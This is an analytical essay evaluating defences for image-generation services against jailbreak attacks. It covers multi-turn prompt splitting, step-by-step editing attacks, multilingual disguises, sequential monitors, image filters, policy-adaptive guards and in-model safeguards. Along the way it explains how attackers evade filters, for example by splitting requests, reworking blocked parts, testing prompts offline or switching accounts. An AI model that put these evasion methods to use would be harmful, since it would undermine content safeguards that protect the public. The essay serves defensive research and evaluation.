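Suppose a service banned pictures of harbours, and a user asked over several turns for still water, a long stone wall and rows of masts. A person reading the whole conversation would recognise a harbour, but a filter trained to detect requests for harbours might not, because the combined text never mentions one. The image model would still produce a picture of a harbour by drawing the water, the wall and the masts together.

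Choi and colleagues ran into much the same limit with translation, which left descriptions in place of names.

Another possible explanation is that the moderation model is not very good at this task. In tests by Jin and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation service missed more than half of the harmful prompts, even though they were complete. A scanner that reassembled every request perfectly would still let through any harmful prompt its filter can't recognise whole. Running the scanner on the original, undivided prompts would help separate the two explanations. If it caught most of those but few of the recombined ones, the loss of meaning would be the main problem. If it missed many of both, the service would need a better filter in the same place.

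Zhao and colleagues give no false positive rate for the scanner, so we don't know how many harmless conversations it wrongly flags in exchange for the small improvement. A longer text contains more that could trigger a filter, so an author illustrating a war memoir over twenty turns might be blocked even if each request passes on its own.

### Looking for improbable text

Zhao and colleagues also tried to detect the splitting itself. A language model gives each word in a text a probability based on the words before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities in one number:

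perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

N is the number of tokens, the word pieces that language models work with, and p is the probability the model gave to each token wᵢ after seeing the earlier ones. A perplexity of 400 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 400 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is low for fluent sentences and high for phrases that a program has cut out of a sentence and joined end to end. A filter could therefore flag any conversation whose combined text has a perplexity above some threshold.

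But ordinary users also leave a string of fragments when they refine a picture, such as "a harbour", "add a fishing boat" and "make it evening". Zhao and colleagues split safe image prompts in the same way as the attack splits prohibited ones, then compared the two groups. The two groups overlapped almost completely. At a threshold of 400, the filter flagged roughly as large a share of the safe conversations as of the prohibited ones, if not larger, so it was close to guessing. At 1,000, it flagged more of the prohibited ones but still missed over 80% of them.

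I wouldn't be the only reader to find this test too harsh on the idea.

The same program split both groups and gave them the same broken style, so a measure of style was bound to have difficulty telling them apart. Real users write their own follow-ups, often in full sentences, and the false positive rate on their conversations could be lower or higher. The more basic problem is that perplexity measures how a conversation is worded, when the service needs to detect what the user is asking for.

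### Monitors that follow the conversation

A sequential monitor rereads the conversation after each new message and estimates whether the requests together serve a harmful goal. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues presented a prominent version in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025) and released a collection of harmful tasks divided into innocent-looking steps. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi tested that monitor's instructions alongside several alternatives in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026). The systems under attack were text agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, so the results apply to image services only by analogy.

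Pramod and colleagues used 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones from the 2025 collection. The harmful tasks had between three and thirteen steps, with a median of seven. A language model, Gemma 4, played the agent and simulated the tools. In a harder version, the researchers inserted unrelated harmless requests between the steps. Each monitor gave messages a suspicion score from 1 to 10 and flagged a conversation once the score reached a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations.

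| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation | The agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| The whole conversation | The combined intent | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The user's messages and tool results (2025 instructions) | The chance of a harmful goal | 94.4% | 13.6% |

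The first two rows show the value of the history most clearly, because both monitors judge the agent's action and differ mainly in what they can read. The monitor with the history missed 5.7% of harmful conversations, compared with 21.6% for the one without it.

The last column counts a flag only if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. Most of the failures were flags that came too early. This would be a smaller problem for an image service than the low percentages suggest, because the monitor that judged combined intent often flagged the user's message just before the agent acted on it. That is a good time for an image service to stop, since no picture exists yet. Other flags came earlier still, and Pramod and colleagues found that many of these fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one of the 21 cases they examined,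 the conversation up to the flag contained nothing harmful, so a legitimate user could have written the same messages.

The allowed false positive rate is also very high. If one conversation in 1,000 were malicious, a monitor with that rate would flag about 100 legitimate conversations for each attack it catches. An image service would need a much lower rate, and the monitors would then catch fewer attacks. Pramod and colleagues also caution that their benchmark is static and doesn't measure how well the monitors would work against someone trying to evade them.

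### Asking the model to think twice

A service can also have the generator examine its own plan. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing*, studied an attack that reaches a prohibited picture through a series of edits. They attributed its success to safeguards that focused on the current turn, and on the user's words more than the picture those words would produce. Their defence, "think-twice prompting", adds an instruction to the request telling the model to examine its plan before drawing anything.

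The researchers tried three versions of the instruction. One told the model to describe the picture it was about to make, one told it to decide whether the picture would be safe, and one told it to do both. A service would normally put such an instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that users don't see. The researchers had no access to the system prompts, so they added the instruction after the user's text.

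An earlier version of the paper, *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Editing Step by Step* (2024), gives the share of attacks that each instruction stopped:

| Instruction | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the picture | 3% | 0% | 55% | 48% | 26% |
| Decide whether it is safe | 90% | 95% | 93% | 98% | 94% |
| Do both | 93% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 97% |

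Most of the benefit came from the safety question. A description alone had almost no effect on the two OpenAI models, which suggests that a model can describe a prohibited picture and still draw it unless something prompts it to decide whether it should.

The test ran 40 attacks on each of four models, so with both instructions about five of 160 attempts got through. The researchers chose attacks that had already beaten all four models, which makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it was. An image generator's output varies from run to run, so some of those attacks would probably have failed on a second attempt even without the defence.

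Even so, 97% is far better than the memory scanner's result. One likely reason is that many of the attacks in this study involved words written inside the picture, so a description of the fully edited picture would contain the whole offensive phrase. The attack by Zhao and colleagues leaves no such phrase to find. But think-twice prompting makes the model say what the picture will show, which is a suitable check for a list of features that add up to something prohibited. A model that answered "this will look like a harbour" would have identified the hidden subject. The instruction is worth testing against that attack.

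All 40 cases were attacks, so the experiment provides no false positive rate. Some false positives are likely, since GPT-4o's own refusals reduced compliance with permitted requests in OpenAI's tests. The researchers also consider the description step inefficient because the model has to write a description before every picture. The four models are now old.

### Stories told across several images

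Leng and colleagues' hateful picture stories passed most checks because each image looked harmless. They also tested a check on all the prompts together. Before the generator drew each new image, a separate language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, read the prompts so far in order and decided whether they revealed hateful intent. If they did, the system ended the session before the story was complete.

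They used 110 hateful sequences, made up of their 55 stories, each in English and Chinese, and wrote a harmless counterpart for each sequence. The counterparts kept the setting and most of the characters. In one pair, an armed hunter who makes a dehumanising remark about three Black children becomes a park ranger who says it is a good day for a hike. A monitor that reacted only to the subject matter would do badly on such pairs.

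The monitor caught 97.3% of the hateful sequences and wrongly stopped two of the 110 harmless ones (1.82%). With so few harmless sequences, the true false positive rate on similar material could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 6%. It might well be lower on ordinary requests, because the harmless sequences were chosen to resemble hateful stories.

This monitor and the memory scanner do nearly the same thing, yet one caught almost everything and the other stopped only a few attacks. There are at least three differences between the experiments that could explain this:

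- The monitor was a general language model with instructions to look for hateful intent in the whole story, while the scanner used a ready-made moderation model.
- The stories kept their characters, actions and captions in plain words and left only the connection between them unstated. The attack on the scanner removed the revealing words themselves.
- Leng and colleagues had written the stories in advance and didn't change them when the monitor objected. The attack on the scanner kept trying.

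These two studies don't show how much each difference contributed. A service can act on the first most easily, because it can replace the scanner's filter without changing anything else.

A monitor that reads only text cannot see the pictures users upload, so Leng and colleagues ran a second test in which the user supplied the first image and the monitor saw it together with all the prompts. It caught 92.6% of 969 hateful stories and flagged none of 990 harmless ones. Some of the drop in accuracy probably came from context that appeared only in the picture. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) found a related weakness in four image-editing systems, which were inconsistent in how their safety decisions handled risks in the text and in the uploaded picture.

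A platform where people share pictures usually can't see the prompts, so it has to judge the finished story. Leng and colleagues tested this with the same 969 hateful and 990 harmless sets of images, with the images in each set either joined into one tall picture or supplied separately in order.

| Check on the finished story | Images | Hateful stories caught | Harmless stories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
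| OpenAI's moderation service | Joined | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Separate | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, direct verdict | Joined | 66.7% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, description first | Joined | 80.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, direct verdict | Separate | 67.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, description first | Separate | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before extra training | Separate | 25.9% | 0.4% |
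| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after extra training | Separate | 78.9% | 5.9% |

The dedicated safety tools did very badly even though they received the whole story, so giving a filter more context isn't enough if it has only learned to judge single images. Having Gemini describe the story before judging it helped in both formats and reduced false positives. This fits the think-twice results, where combining a description with a safety decision also worked best.

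Training on only 200 hateful and 200 harmless sets greatly improved the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Some of the test stories had appeared in training in other versions. On the 25 that hadn't, the model still caught 76.7% of the hateful sets, so it had learned more than particular plots. Its false positive rate on those stories was 7.1%, which is high for a platform where nearly all picture stories are innocent.

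None of these checks matched the monitor that read the prompts. Users have to tell the generator what to draw, and their instructions are often more explicit than the pictures. A separate model also seems to be a better judge than the generator itself. When Leng and colleagues asked an image generator, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, for verdicts on 100 stories, it was right only 68.0% of the time, partly because it often produced a picture instead of an answer. Think-twice prompting relies on the generator's own judgment, so it might have the same problem on such models.

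### Repeated refusals in a user's history

In Zhao and colleagues' system, messages that the prompt filter blocks never enter the memory, so the scanner can't detect the repeated refusals that are the clearest sign of recursive rewriting.

Their experiments suggest that this sign is substantial. On UnsafeDiff, the full attack used 10.26 queries on average and succeeded 28.7% of the time. When the researchers made it discard blocked parts instead of reworking them, it used 4.02 queries and succeeded 19.0% of the time, so more than half of the full attack's queries came from reworking blocked parts. A service that prevented such retries might gain about as much as it would from the scanner, though this is inferred from a weakened attack, not from a test of a defence.

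Researchers have studied this kind of detection mainly in systems other than image generators. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes a simple version that stores a user's last k queries and treats a new query as part of an attack if its average distance from them falls below a threshold. This method is suited to catching attackers who send many slightly different versions of one input.

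Looking for similar queries suits image services less well, because ordinary users also send them when they refine a picture. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) notes that similar harmless queries, such as stills from a security camera, can set off detectors that rely on similarity. Someone who adjusts a harbour scene ten times would look much like an attacker. These detectors could also miss a harmful request split into parts, since the parts may have little in common.

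Counting refusals avoids some of these false alarms. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) describes a design for tutoring software that limits a student's access after a certain number of consecutive blocked messages and flags sessions in which messages arrive unusually fast. Its developers had not yet measured the accuracy of these rules, because fixed test sets contain no repeated attempts.

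The threshold would be hard to choose for an image service because a filter's mistakes aren't independent. The illustrator of a war memoir may have one request after another refused because of the subject, and will naturally reword each of them. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests, three in a row would therefore be blocked more often than the one time in a million that independent mistakes would produce. A cautious service might respond to several refusals with a stricter filter or a human review before it suspends anyone.

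An attacker can also spread attempts over several accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) defines defences that track a user's past queries under a stable account, and notes that attackers may evade them by switching accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tries to solve this by connecting suspicious sessions from different accounts. In its tests on cyberattacks, with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 85.0% of attack campaigns while flagging 4.30% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor had to flag 9.01% to catch as many. On a popular image service, flagging 4.30% of harmless conversations would still affect many people.

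Refusal histories also help only when the attacker does the trial and error on the service itself. Zhao and colleagues refined their prompts on the simulated system before sending them to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, so those companies could not see most of the refusals.

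## Checking the finished image

An attacker can ask for a harbour over six messages without using the word, but if the attack works, the finished picture shows a harbour. An image filter can therefore check the picture without any information about the request's wording, language or number of messages.

A prompt filter updated to stop one attack learns that attack's wording, so the next attack may evade it by using different wording. An image filter updated to catch one kind of prohibited picture should in principle work against any attack that produces that picture, including new ones. However, it can't catch harm that is spread over several images, as in the picture stories that Leng and colleagues studied, and current image filters often fail to recognise the content they are meant to block.

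### How image filters decide

The simplest image filter is a classifier. Developers train it on labelled pictures, and it then scores each new picture on the categories in its training data. One widely used example, from the company Falconsai, checks only whether a picture is "not safe for work".

Other filters rely on embeddings, which are vectors that represent what a picture shows. They usually come from CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into vectors in such a way that a picture ends up close to texts that describe it. The safety checker supplied with Stable Diffusion compares each picture with 17 sensitive concepts and blocks it if

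cos(v, cⱼ) > tⱼ for any concept j,

where v is the picture's vector, cⱼ is the vector for concept j, and tⱼ is the threshold for that concept. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. This is much like the concept list in *Latent Guard*, applied to pictures instead of prompts. Another detector, Q16, also works from CLIP vectors but looks for harmful content more generally.

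These older filters are still respectable at the task they were built for. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, collected results on UnsafeBench, a set of labelled pictures covering nine kinds of harm. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of flagged pictures that are really unsafe) with recall R (the share of unsafe pictures that the filter flags):

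F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On sexual content, four older filters scored between 62.4 and 78.5 out of 100, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small general model that reads both pictures and text, scored 35.5. But three of the four filters have scores only for sexual content, and the fourth scored only 29.2 on hate. Adding a category to a classifier requires collecting labelled pictures and retraining it.

In theory, a vision-language model avoids the retraining. The developer gives it the picture and a written policy, and asks whether the picture breaks the policy. LlavaGuard, an open filter of this type, returns a rating, a category and a short rationale. After a new attack, a service could add a paragraph to the policy and have the update running the same day. *LlavaGuard* (2024) reports that the filter adjusts its ratings appropriately when the policy changes, but later tests support this only in part.

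### Which stage stops more split requests

Zhao and colleagues ran their splitting attack on their simulated service with different filters switched on. The results appear to come from UnsafeDiff, the smaller of their two prompt sets, because the figures for OpenAI's pair of filters exactly match those for that set.

| Filters switched on | Average attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
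| Prompt filter only (three tested) | 45.3% | 5.23 |
| Image filter only (six tested) | 34.6% | 7.70 |
| One of each (seven pairs tested) | 33.6% | 6.53 |

Image filters stopped more attacks than prompt filters did and made the attacker work harder. This would be expected if the attack splits a harmful request into parts that appear together in the finished image. The attack also builds its request over several turns, and the image filter can check a picture at each one.

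On these averages, adding a prompt filter to an image filter reduces the attack's success rate by only one percentage point. This slightly understates the prompt filters' effect, because the two averages cover different image filters. The image-only average includes LlavaGuard and Meta's Llama Guard, which aren't in any of the seven pairs. When each pair is compared with its own image filter working alone, adding the prompt filter lowers the average success rate from 36.6% to 33.6%, still only about three points.

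The differences between individual image filters were larger:

| Image filter, used alone | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 42.3% | 5.42 |
| Llama Guard | 41.3% | 6.64 |
| Falconsai classifier | 36.0% | 4.02 |
| Q16 | 34.3% | 10.64 |
| OpenAI image moderation | 30.7% | 8.32 |
| LlavaGuard | 22.7% | 11.14 |

LlavaGuard on its own did much better than the average pair of filters, and better than even the best pair, OpenAI's two filters, which let 28.7% through. These results favour replacing a service's image filter with a good one over adding a second mediocre filter. The obvious next experiment would be to test LlavaGuard with a prompt filter.

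The smaller gaps may be due to chance. If each figure comes from 300 runs, as the rounding suggests, chance alone could easily move it by five points in either direction, and by more if repeated runs of the same prompt tend to end the same way. One pair of filters let through 43.7%, more than either filter did alone (40.0% and 36.0%). Adding a filter might conceivably push the attack towards better disguises, since the attack responds to refusals, but chance is the more likely explanation. Chance could also explain the six-point gap between LlavaGuard and the best pair, but probably not the eleven-point gap between LlavaGuard and the average pair.

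Llama Guard did poorly because it was not designed to judge newly generated pictures. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024), the Meta paper that introduced this version, describes a tool that classifies the user's prompt or the chat model's reply in conversations about images. *LlavaGuard* found that this version rated nearly every image safe. That paper presents a rival filter, so its comparison could be biased, but Leng and colleagues saw the same tendency in the next version of Llama Guard.

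Even with LlavaGuard, the attack succeeded more than a fifth of the time. It used about eleven queries on average, which one person could easily send in an afternoon.

### Judging a description of the picture

Zhao and colleagues also tried a defence in which a model captions the picture and a text filter judges the caption. They reasoned that text filters are better than image filters at detecting implied meaning, so a caption that stated the meaning openly would be easier to catch.

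They tested the caption check both as a replacement for OpenAI's image filter and alongside it. OpenAI's prompt filter was on throughout.

| Checks on the finished picture | Attack success, VBCDE | Attack success, UnsafeDiff |
|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 47.3% |
| Caption check only | 41.7% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI image filter only | 32.3% | 28.7% |
| Both | 26.7% | 24.7% |

Replacing the existing image check with the caption check raised the attack's success rate on VBCDE from 32.3% to 41.7%, though the caption check alone was still better than no image check, as the UnsafeDiff column shows. Using both checks lowered the success rate on VBCDE to 26.7% and slightly increased the number of queries the attacker needed, from 12.18 to 12.63.

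The harm from the replacement is fairly well established, since it appears on both prompt sets and is too large for chance to explain easily. It is less certain that adding the caption check helped. Assuming 300 runs per figure again, successful attacks across both sets fell from 183 to 154 out of 600, and a difference at least that large would occur about 6% of the time if the check did nothing. The memory scanner helped about as much, and the evidence for it was slightly stronger.

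The reasoning behind the defence doesn't fit this attack very well, because the defence sends the picture back to a text filter, which was the weaker kind of filter in the same study. OpenAI's text filter let through 47.3% of attacks when used alone, compared with 30.7% for its image filter.

Captions can also leave out the harmful details. Piao and colleagues noticed that vision-language models tend to describe harmful pictures vaguely. Captions from Qwen2.5-VL typically omitted the explicit parts, which the researchers attribute to the model's safety training. To get accurate captions for training a filter, they had a more permissive model restore the missing details. A filter trained on the restored captions scored 67.0 on UnsafeBench, compared with 53.2 for one trained without them. A captioner that describes harmful content plainly might therefore improve the defence.

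Running a text filter on a caption of the image wouldn't catch everything. The caption may list the parts of a scene without describing what the scene shows as a whole, and the filter would then have the same problem as the memory scanner.

Describing a picture before judging it helped in Leng and colleagues' tests, but the same model did both and could still see the picture when judging it. In the caption defence, the filter never sees the picture.

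### A policy written for one kind of picture

Fabricated political pictures are difficult for image filters because each part is usually acceptable on its own. Choi and colleagues tested four open filters on 207 pictures that their multilingual attack had obtained from GPT-4o. These pictures had already passed whatever image check OpenAI was using, since ChatGPT had delivered them. For comparison, the researchers added 207 harmless pictures of political figures, for example standing in front of the public.

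| Filter | Political pictures caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Falconsai classifier | 0.0% | 1% |
| Marqo classifier | 7.25% | 1% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 15.46% | 1% |
| LlavaGuard, default policy | 15.94% | 0% |
| LlavaGuard, political policy | 47.83% | 0.48% |

The first three filters produce scores, so the researchers could set a threshold that gave a chosen false positive rate. LlavaGuard outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", so they could not adjust its rate this way. The other filters still performed poorly when allowed more false positives. At a 5% false positive rate, the Stable Diffusion checker caught a third of the political pictures and Falconsai caught 1.4%.

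LlavaGuard was the best filter in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, but with its default policy, which covers ten kinds of unsafe content, it missed 174 of these 207 pictures. It assessed the elements of a scene separately. For example, it caught some pictures because of a hate symbol or a tank, without connecting the object to the person. It also tended to treat formal clothes and ceremonial gestures as signs of safety. It described a picture of a politician giving a Nazi salute to a crowd as "a person in a suit waving a hand" and rated it safe.

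Choi and colleagues then added an eleventh category to the policy, with detailed criteria for pictures that place a real political figure in a sensitive context. Without any retraining, the filter caught 99 pictures instead of 33, and it assigned 84 of them to the new category. That is a large gain from editing a text file, and no other targeted update in this field seems to take so little work.

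The false positive rate of 0.48% represents one wrongly flagged picture out of 207. With so few harmless pictures, the true rate on similar ones could be from about 0.01% to 2.7%. The harmless pictures also seem easy to classify. A news illustration of a politician facing protesters with offensive banners, or a textbook picture of a dictator under his own flag, would be a much harder test of a policy about politicians in sensitive contexts. The new category is also most likely to block requests like these by mistake.

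The filter still missed 108 of the 207 pictures, and Choi and colleagues identify three abilities that it lacked:

- **Recognising the person.** It often described heads of state as "a man in a suit". If it doesn't know who the person is, the new category doesn't apply.
- **Reading other languages.** When the writing in a picture wasn't in English, the filter tended to rate the picture safe for that reason.
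- **Telling a fabricated statement from a real one.** It read slogans about disputed territory as statements of fact, and couldn't judge whether the politician holding the sign actually held that view.

A service could work on the first two with additional tools, such as one that transcribes and translates any writing in the picture. The third is harder, because a picture of a politician holding a sign doesn't show what the politician believes. A filter would need either outside knowledge or a blanket rule against images of real politicians holding slogans, and such a rule would also block accurate illustrations.

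### Whether filters follow a new policy

The political policy worked partly because LlavaGuard responded somewhat to it. Two newer studies tested whether image filters respond reliably to the policies they are given, and found that they mostly don't.

Piao and colleagues used an image editor to turn unsafe pictures into nearly identical safe ones, for example by replacing a weapon with a camera. People then labeled 62 of these pairs under five policies, which ranged from allowing everything to banning even a kiss. Under the most permissive policy, LlavaGuard-7B still called about half of the pictures unsafe. QwenGuard-7B, a version of LlavaGuard built on a Qwen model, scored 84.6 on LlavaGuard's own benchmark but averaged only 32.8 across the five policies. The general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no safety training of this kind, averaged 48.7.

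No real service would adopt either of the two extreme policies. Under the more conventional of the strict policies, LlavaGuard-7B scored 66.1. Adding a prohibition, as Choi and colleagues did, is probably also easier for such a filter than dropping one it learned in training.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a more direct test in *PolicyShiftGuard*. They paired 265 pictures with different policies, so that nearly every picture was acceptable under one policy and prohibited under another. For example, a medical service might allow nudity in an anatomy picture that a children's service would block. Their main score is based on pairs of policies that require opposite answers for the same picture, and a filter succeeds only if it gets both right. A filter that blocks everything scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss would get both right about a quarter of the time.

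| Filter | Both answers right | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.6% | 0.28 s |
| QwenGuard-7B | 9.6% | 0.21 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% | 1.07 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 1.04 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6% | 5.96 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 72.1% | 0.16 s |

The dedicated filters near the top of the table rarely changed their answer when the policy changed. Large general models did better, but the best got only about half of the pairs right.

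PolicyShiftGuard is the researchers' own filter. They trained it on matched pairs in which the picture stays the same and only the policy differs, with a penalty of

L = max(0, m − [s(q⁺) − s(q⁻)])

Here q⁺ is the picture with a policy that prohibits it, q⁻ is the same picture with a policy that allows it, s is the filter's score for "unsafe", and m is a margin. The penalty is zero only when the score is at least m higher under the prohibiting policy than under the allowing one. The filter can't achieve this by learning what unsafe pictures look like, because the picture is the same in both cases. Removing this penalty while keeping the rest of the training lowered the average F1 score from 76.9 to 59.2.

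The 72.1% is an average over two halves of the test, one of which uses the same family of policies as the training. The other half matters more for a service responding to a new attack, since its policies were new to the filter. On that half, PolicyShiftGuard got both answers right more often than Gemini 3 Flash (70.4% against 55.9%), but Gemini was more accurate on individual decisions (78.3% against 69.9%), so it isn't clear which would work better for a newly written rule. People who took the same test were right about 90% of the time, so some of the remaining errors may come from disputable labels.

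The results also give mixed support for having a model reason before it answers. Reasoning raised the paired score of Qwen3.5-35B, a general model, from 18.6% to 29.8%, but it increased the time per decision from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds. A version of PolicyShiftGuard-7B trained to reason first scored 12.3 F1 points lower than the one trained to answer immediately.

Song and colleagues found that filters worked better on nudity and violence than on categories that depend on fine detail, such as private information and writing inside pictures. The political pictures also depend on fine detail, and half of Choi and colleagues' original requests involved a written slogan. A stronger model given the same political policy might well catch more than LlavaGuard's 47.83%, as long as it will identify real people. This would be simple to test and worth doing.

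### Whether layers fail independently

Services stack filters in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two filters fail independently, the share of attacks that beats both is the product of the shares that beat each one. The second filter helps less when the two miss the same attacks, and it adds nothing if every attack that beats the first also beats the second.

Choi and colleagues tested a combined defence against 240 disguised requests on GPT-4o. Translating the prompts before the prompt filter checked them left 44 requests successful. The researchers then generated images from those 44 and checked them using LlavaGuard with the political policy. LlavaGuard caught 16, leaving 28 successful requests and a final attack success rate of 11.67%.

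On the 207 pictures from the undefended attack, the same filter had missed 108, or 52.17%. If its mistakes had nothing to do with translation, it should have missed about the same share of the 44:

44 × 0.5217 ≈ 23

Under independence, the final rate would have been 23/240, or about 9.6%. Five more pictures than that got through, and the image filter's detection rate fell from 47.8% to 36.4%.

The image filter did somewhat worse than usual on the requests that translation missed. Choi and colleagues describe the failures of the two layers as complementary, but if that were true in a strong sense, the image filter should have done better than usual on those requests. A plausible reason is that translation fails when the filter can't identify who or what an indirect description refers to, and the image filter fails when it can't identify who is in the picture. An obscure politician or an unfamiliar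 symbol could easily make both fail.

But 44 pictures are too few to show whether the image filter's detection rate really fell. If the true rate were still 47.8%, the filter would catch 16 or fewer of 44 about 9% of the time by chance. The 16 catches are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 24% and 51%. A rate of 24% would leave a final attack success rate of about 14%, and a rate of 51% would leave about 9%. To distinguish reliably between detection rates of 36% and 48%, a study would need roughly 150 pictures that had survived translation. If requests survived at the same rate as here, the study would have to start with about 800 disguised requests instead of 240.

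A similar calculation works for Zhao and colleagues' caption results. On UnsafeDiff, 47.3% of attacks succeeded without an image check. The caption check alone reduced this to 36.0%, about 76% of the original rate, and OpenAI's image filter alone reduced it to 28.7%, about 61%. If the two checks failed independently, using both would leave about 22% (47.3% × 0.76 × 0.61), compared with the observed 24.7%. The gap again suggests that their failures overlap more than independent ones would, but it is again small enough to be chance. This attack also changed its prompts in response to refusals, so the calculation is only approximate.

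Both cases suggest that multiplying failure rates somewhat overstates how well a layered defence works. The second layer was still worth having in both cases. In Choi and colleagues' test, the image filter stopped more than a third of the attacks that translation had missed. The image filter alone would have let 108 of the 240 requests (45%) succeed.

False positives are harder to estimate. A legitimate request has to pass every layer, so each added filter can only increase the number of people a service turns away. Choi and colleagues measured false positives for the image filter but not for translation, so the total for the combined defence is unknown.

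## Safeguards inside the image model

Filters don't change the image model, which can still draw everything it learned in training. A prompt that gets past both the prompt filter and the image filter therefore produces the prohibited picture. For this reason, some researchers try to change how the model generates images. If the model can't draw a prohibited scene, or a safeguard steers it away from the scene during generation, rewording the prompt should help an attacker much less.

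This reasoning holds only if the safeguard responds to the content of the picture. Some defences inside the model first score the prompt to decide whether to act, so they still depend on its wording.

### How the prompt steers the picture

A diffusion model doesn't work from words directly. A text encoder first turns the prompt into a text embedding, a set of vectors that represent its meaning. The noise that the model removes step by step is in a compressed form of the picture called the latent. At each step, a network predicts this noise:

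ε = U(z_t, t, E(P))

Here P is the prompt, E is the text encoder, z_t is the latent at step t, U is the network, and ε is the predicted noise. At the end, a decoder turns the latent into a picture. The embedding affects every prediction, so it shapes the whole picture.

Developers can add something to the embedding, change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or inspect and repair the picture before the user sees it.

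### A learned addition to the prompt

*PromptSafe* puts extra vectors in front of the user's prompt embedding to steer the model towards a safe version of the request. These vectors don't correspond to any words. The researchers trained one for each of four kinds of content (sexual, violent, political and disturbing) and used all four together.

For training, GPT-4o rewrote unsafe prompts as safe ones with a similar meaning. The researchers kept 572 pairs in which the rewritten prompt stayed close to the original and produced a safe picture. The training compares the model's noise predictions:

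L_tri = max(0, ‖ε̃_m − ε_s‖² − ‖ε̃_m − ε_m‖² + M)

ε_m is the prediction for the unsafe prompt, ε_s is the one for its safe rewrite, and ε̃_m is the one for the unsafe prompt with the safety vector added. The loss reaches zero once the third prediction is closer to the safe one than to the unsafe one by a margin M. A second loss penalises the vector for changing what the model draws from a safe prompt.

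The total loss is λ times the first term plus (1 − λ) times the second, so a higher λ favours safety over quality. On sexual content, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.8 cut the share of unsafe pictures from 66.5% to 1.0%, but it also lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, from 26.33 to 20.34. That is a large drop, since the undefended model and the finished defence differ by only 0.26 on ordinary captions.

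The finished defence avoids most of this loss with a gating network, a small classifier that estimates how harmful a prompt is. Its score γ runs from 0 to 1 and multiplies the safety vector, so a prompt that seems harmless goes through almost unchanged. On ordinary photo captions, the defended model's CLIP score was 26.30, compared with 26.56 for the undefended model, and generation took no longer.

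| Prompts, tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Unsafe pictures, undefended | With PromptSafe |
|---|---|---|
| The four kinds of content used in training | 38.19% | 2.36% |
| Five kinds left out of training | 14.5% | 2.0% |
| MMA, attack prompts for sexual content | 88.0% | 1.5% |
| CogMorph, a jailbreak method | 13.75% | 1.25% |
| RT-Attack, a jailbreak method | 8.40% | 0.42% |

The MMA result is the most impressive, because the undefended model failed on nearly all of those prompts. The two jailbreak methods rarely worked even on the undefended model, so the defence had little to stop. The five new kinds of content are also not entirely new, since one of them is "shocking" content and the training had covered "disturbing" content.

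The researchers also ran two white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and can tamper with its internal calculations. One distorted the noise predictions during the training of the safety vectors, which raised the share of unsafe outputs by almost half, from 6.25% to 9.13%. The 6.25% baseline is higher than the 2.36% in the main results, apparently because this experiment used different training settings. Users of an image service cannot access the training, so this test provides little evidence about jailbreaks.

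The other attack distorted the prompt's embedding to mislead the gating network, and raised the unsafe share from 6.25% to 11.00%. The gating network's detection rate for malicious prompts fell from 99.13% to 69.63%. The average harm score it gave them fell from 0.99 to 0.59, so the safety vector still applied at more than half strength, which may be why the unsafe share didn't rise further. Results also worsened for harmless prompts, whose average harm score rose from 0.07 to 0.34 and whose CLIP score fell from 26.10 to 24.59.

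This second test is more relevant to a real service because the gating network is effectively a prompt classifier, and careful wording might mislead it too. The 11.00% figure may be too high for an attacker who can send only text, since they can't shift an embedding in any direction they like. It may also be too low, because the attack targeted only the gating network's output, and nobody used the results of each attempt to search for prompts that would produce a prohibited picture.

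### Removing a concept from the weights

Concept removal, which most papers call concept erasure, retrains the model so that it no longer draws a particular thing. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, give the usual form of the objective:

L = ‖Φ(c_sur) − Φ_θ(c_tar)‖²

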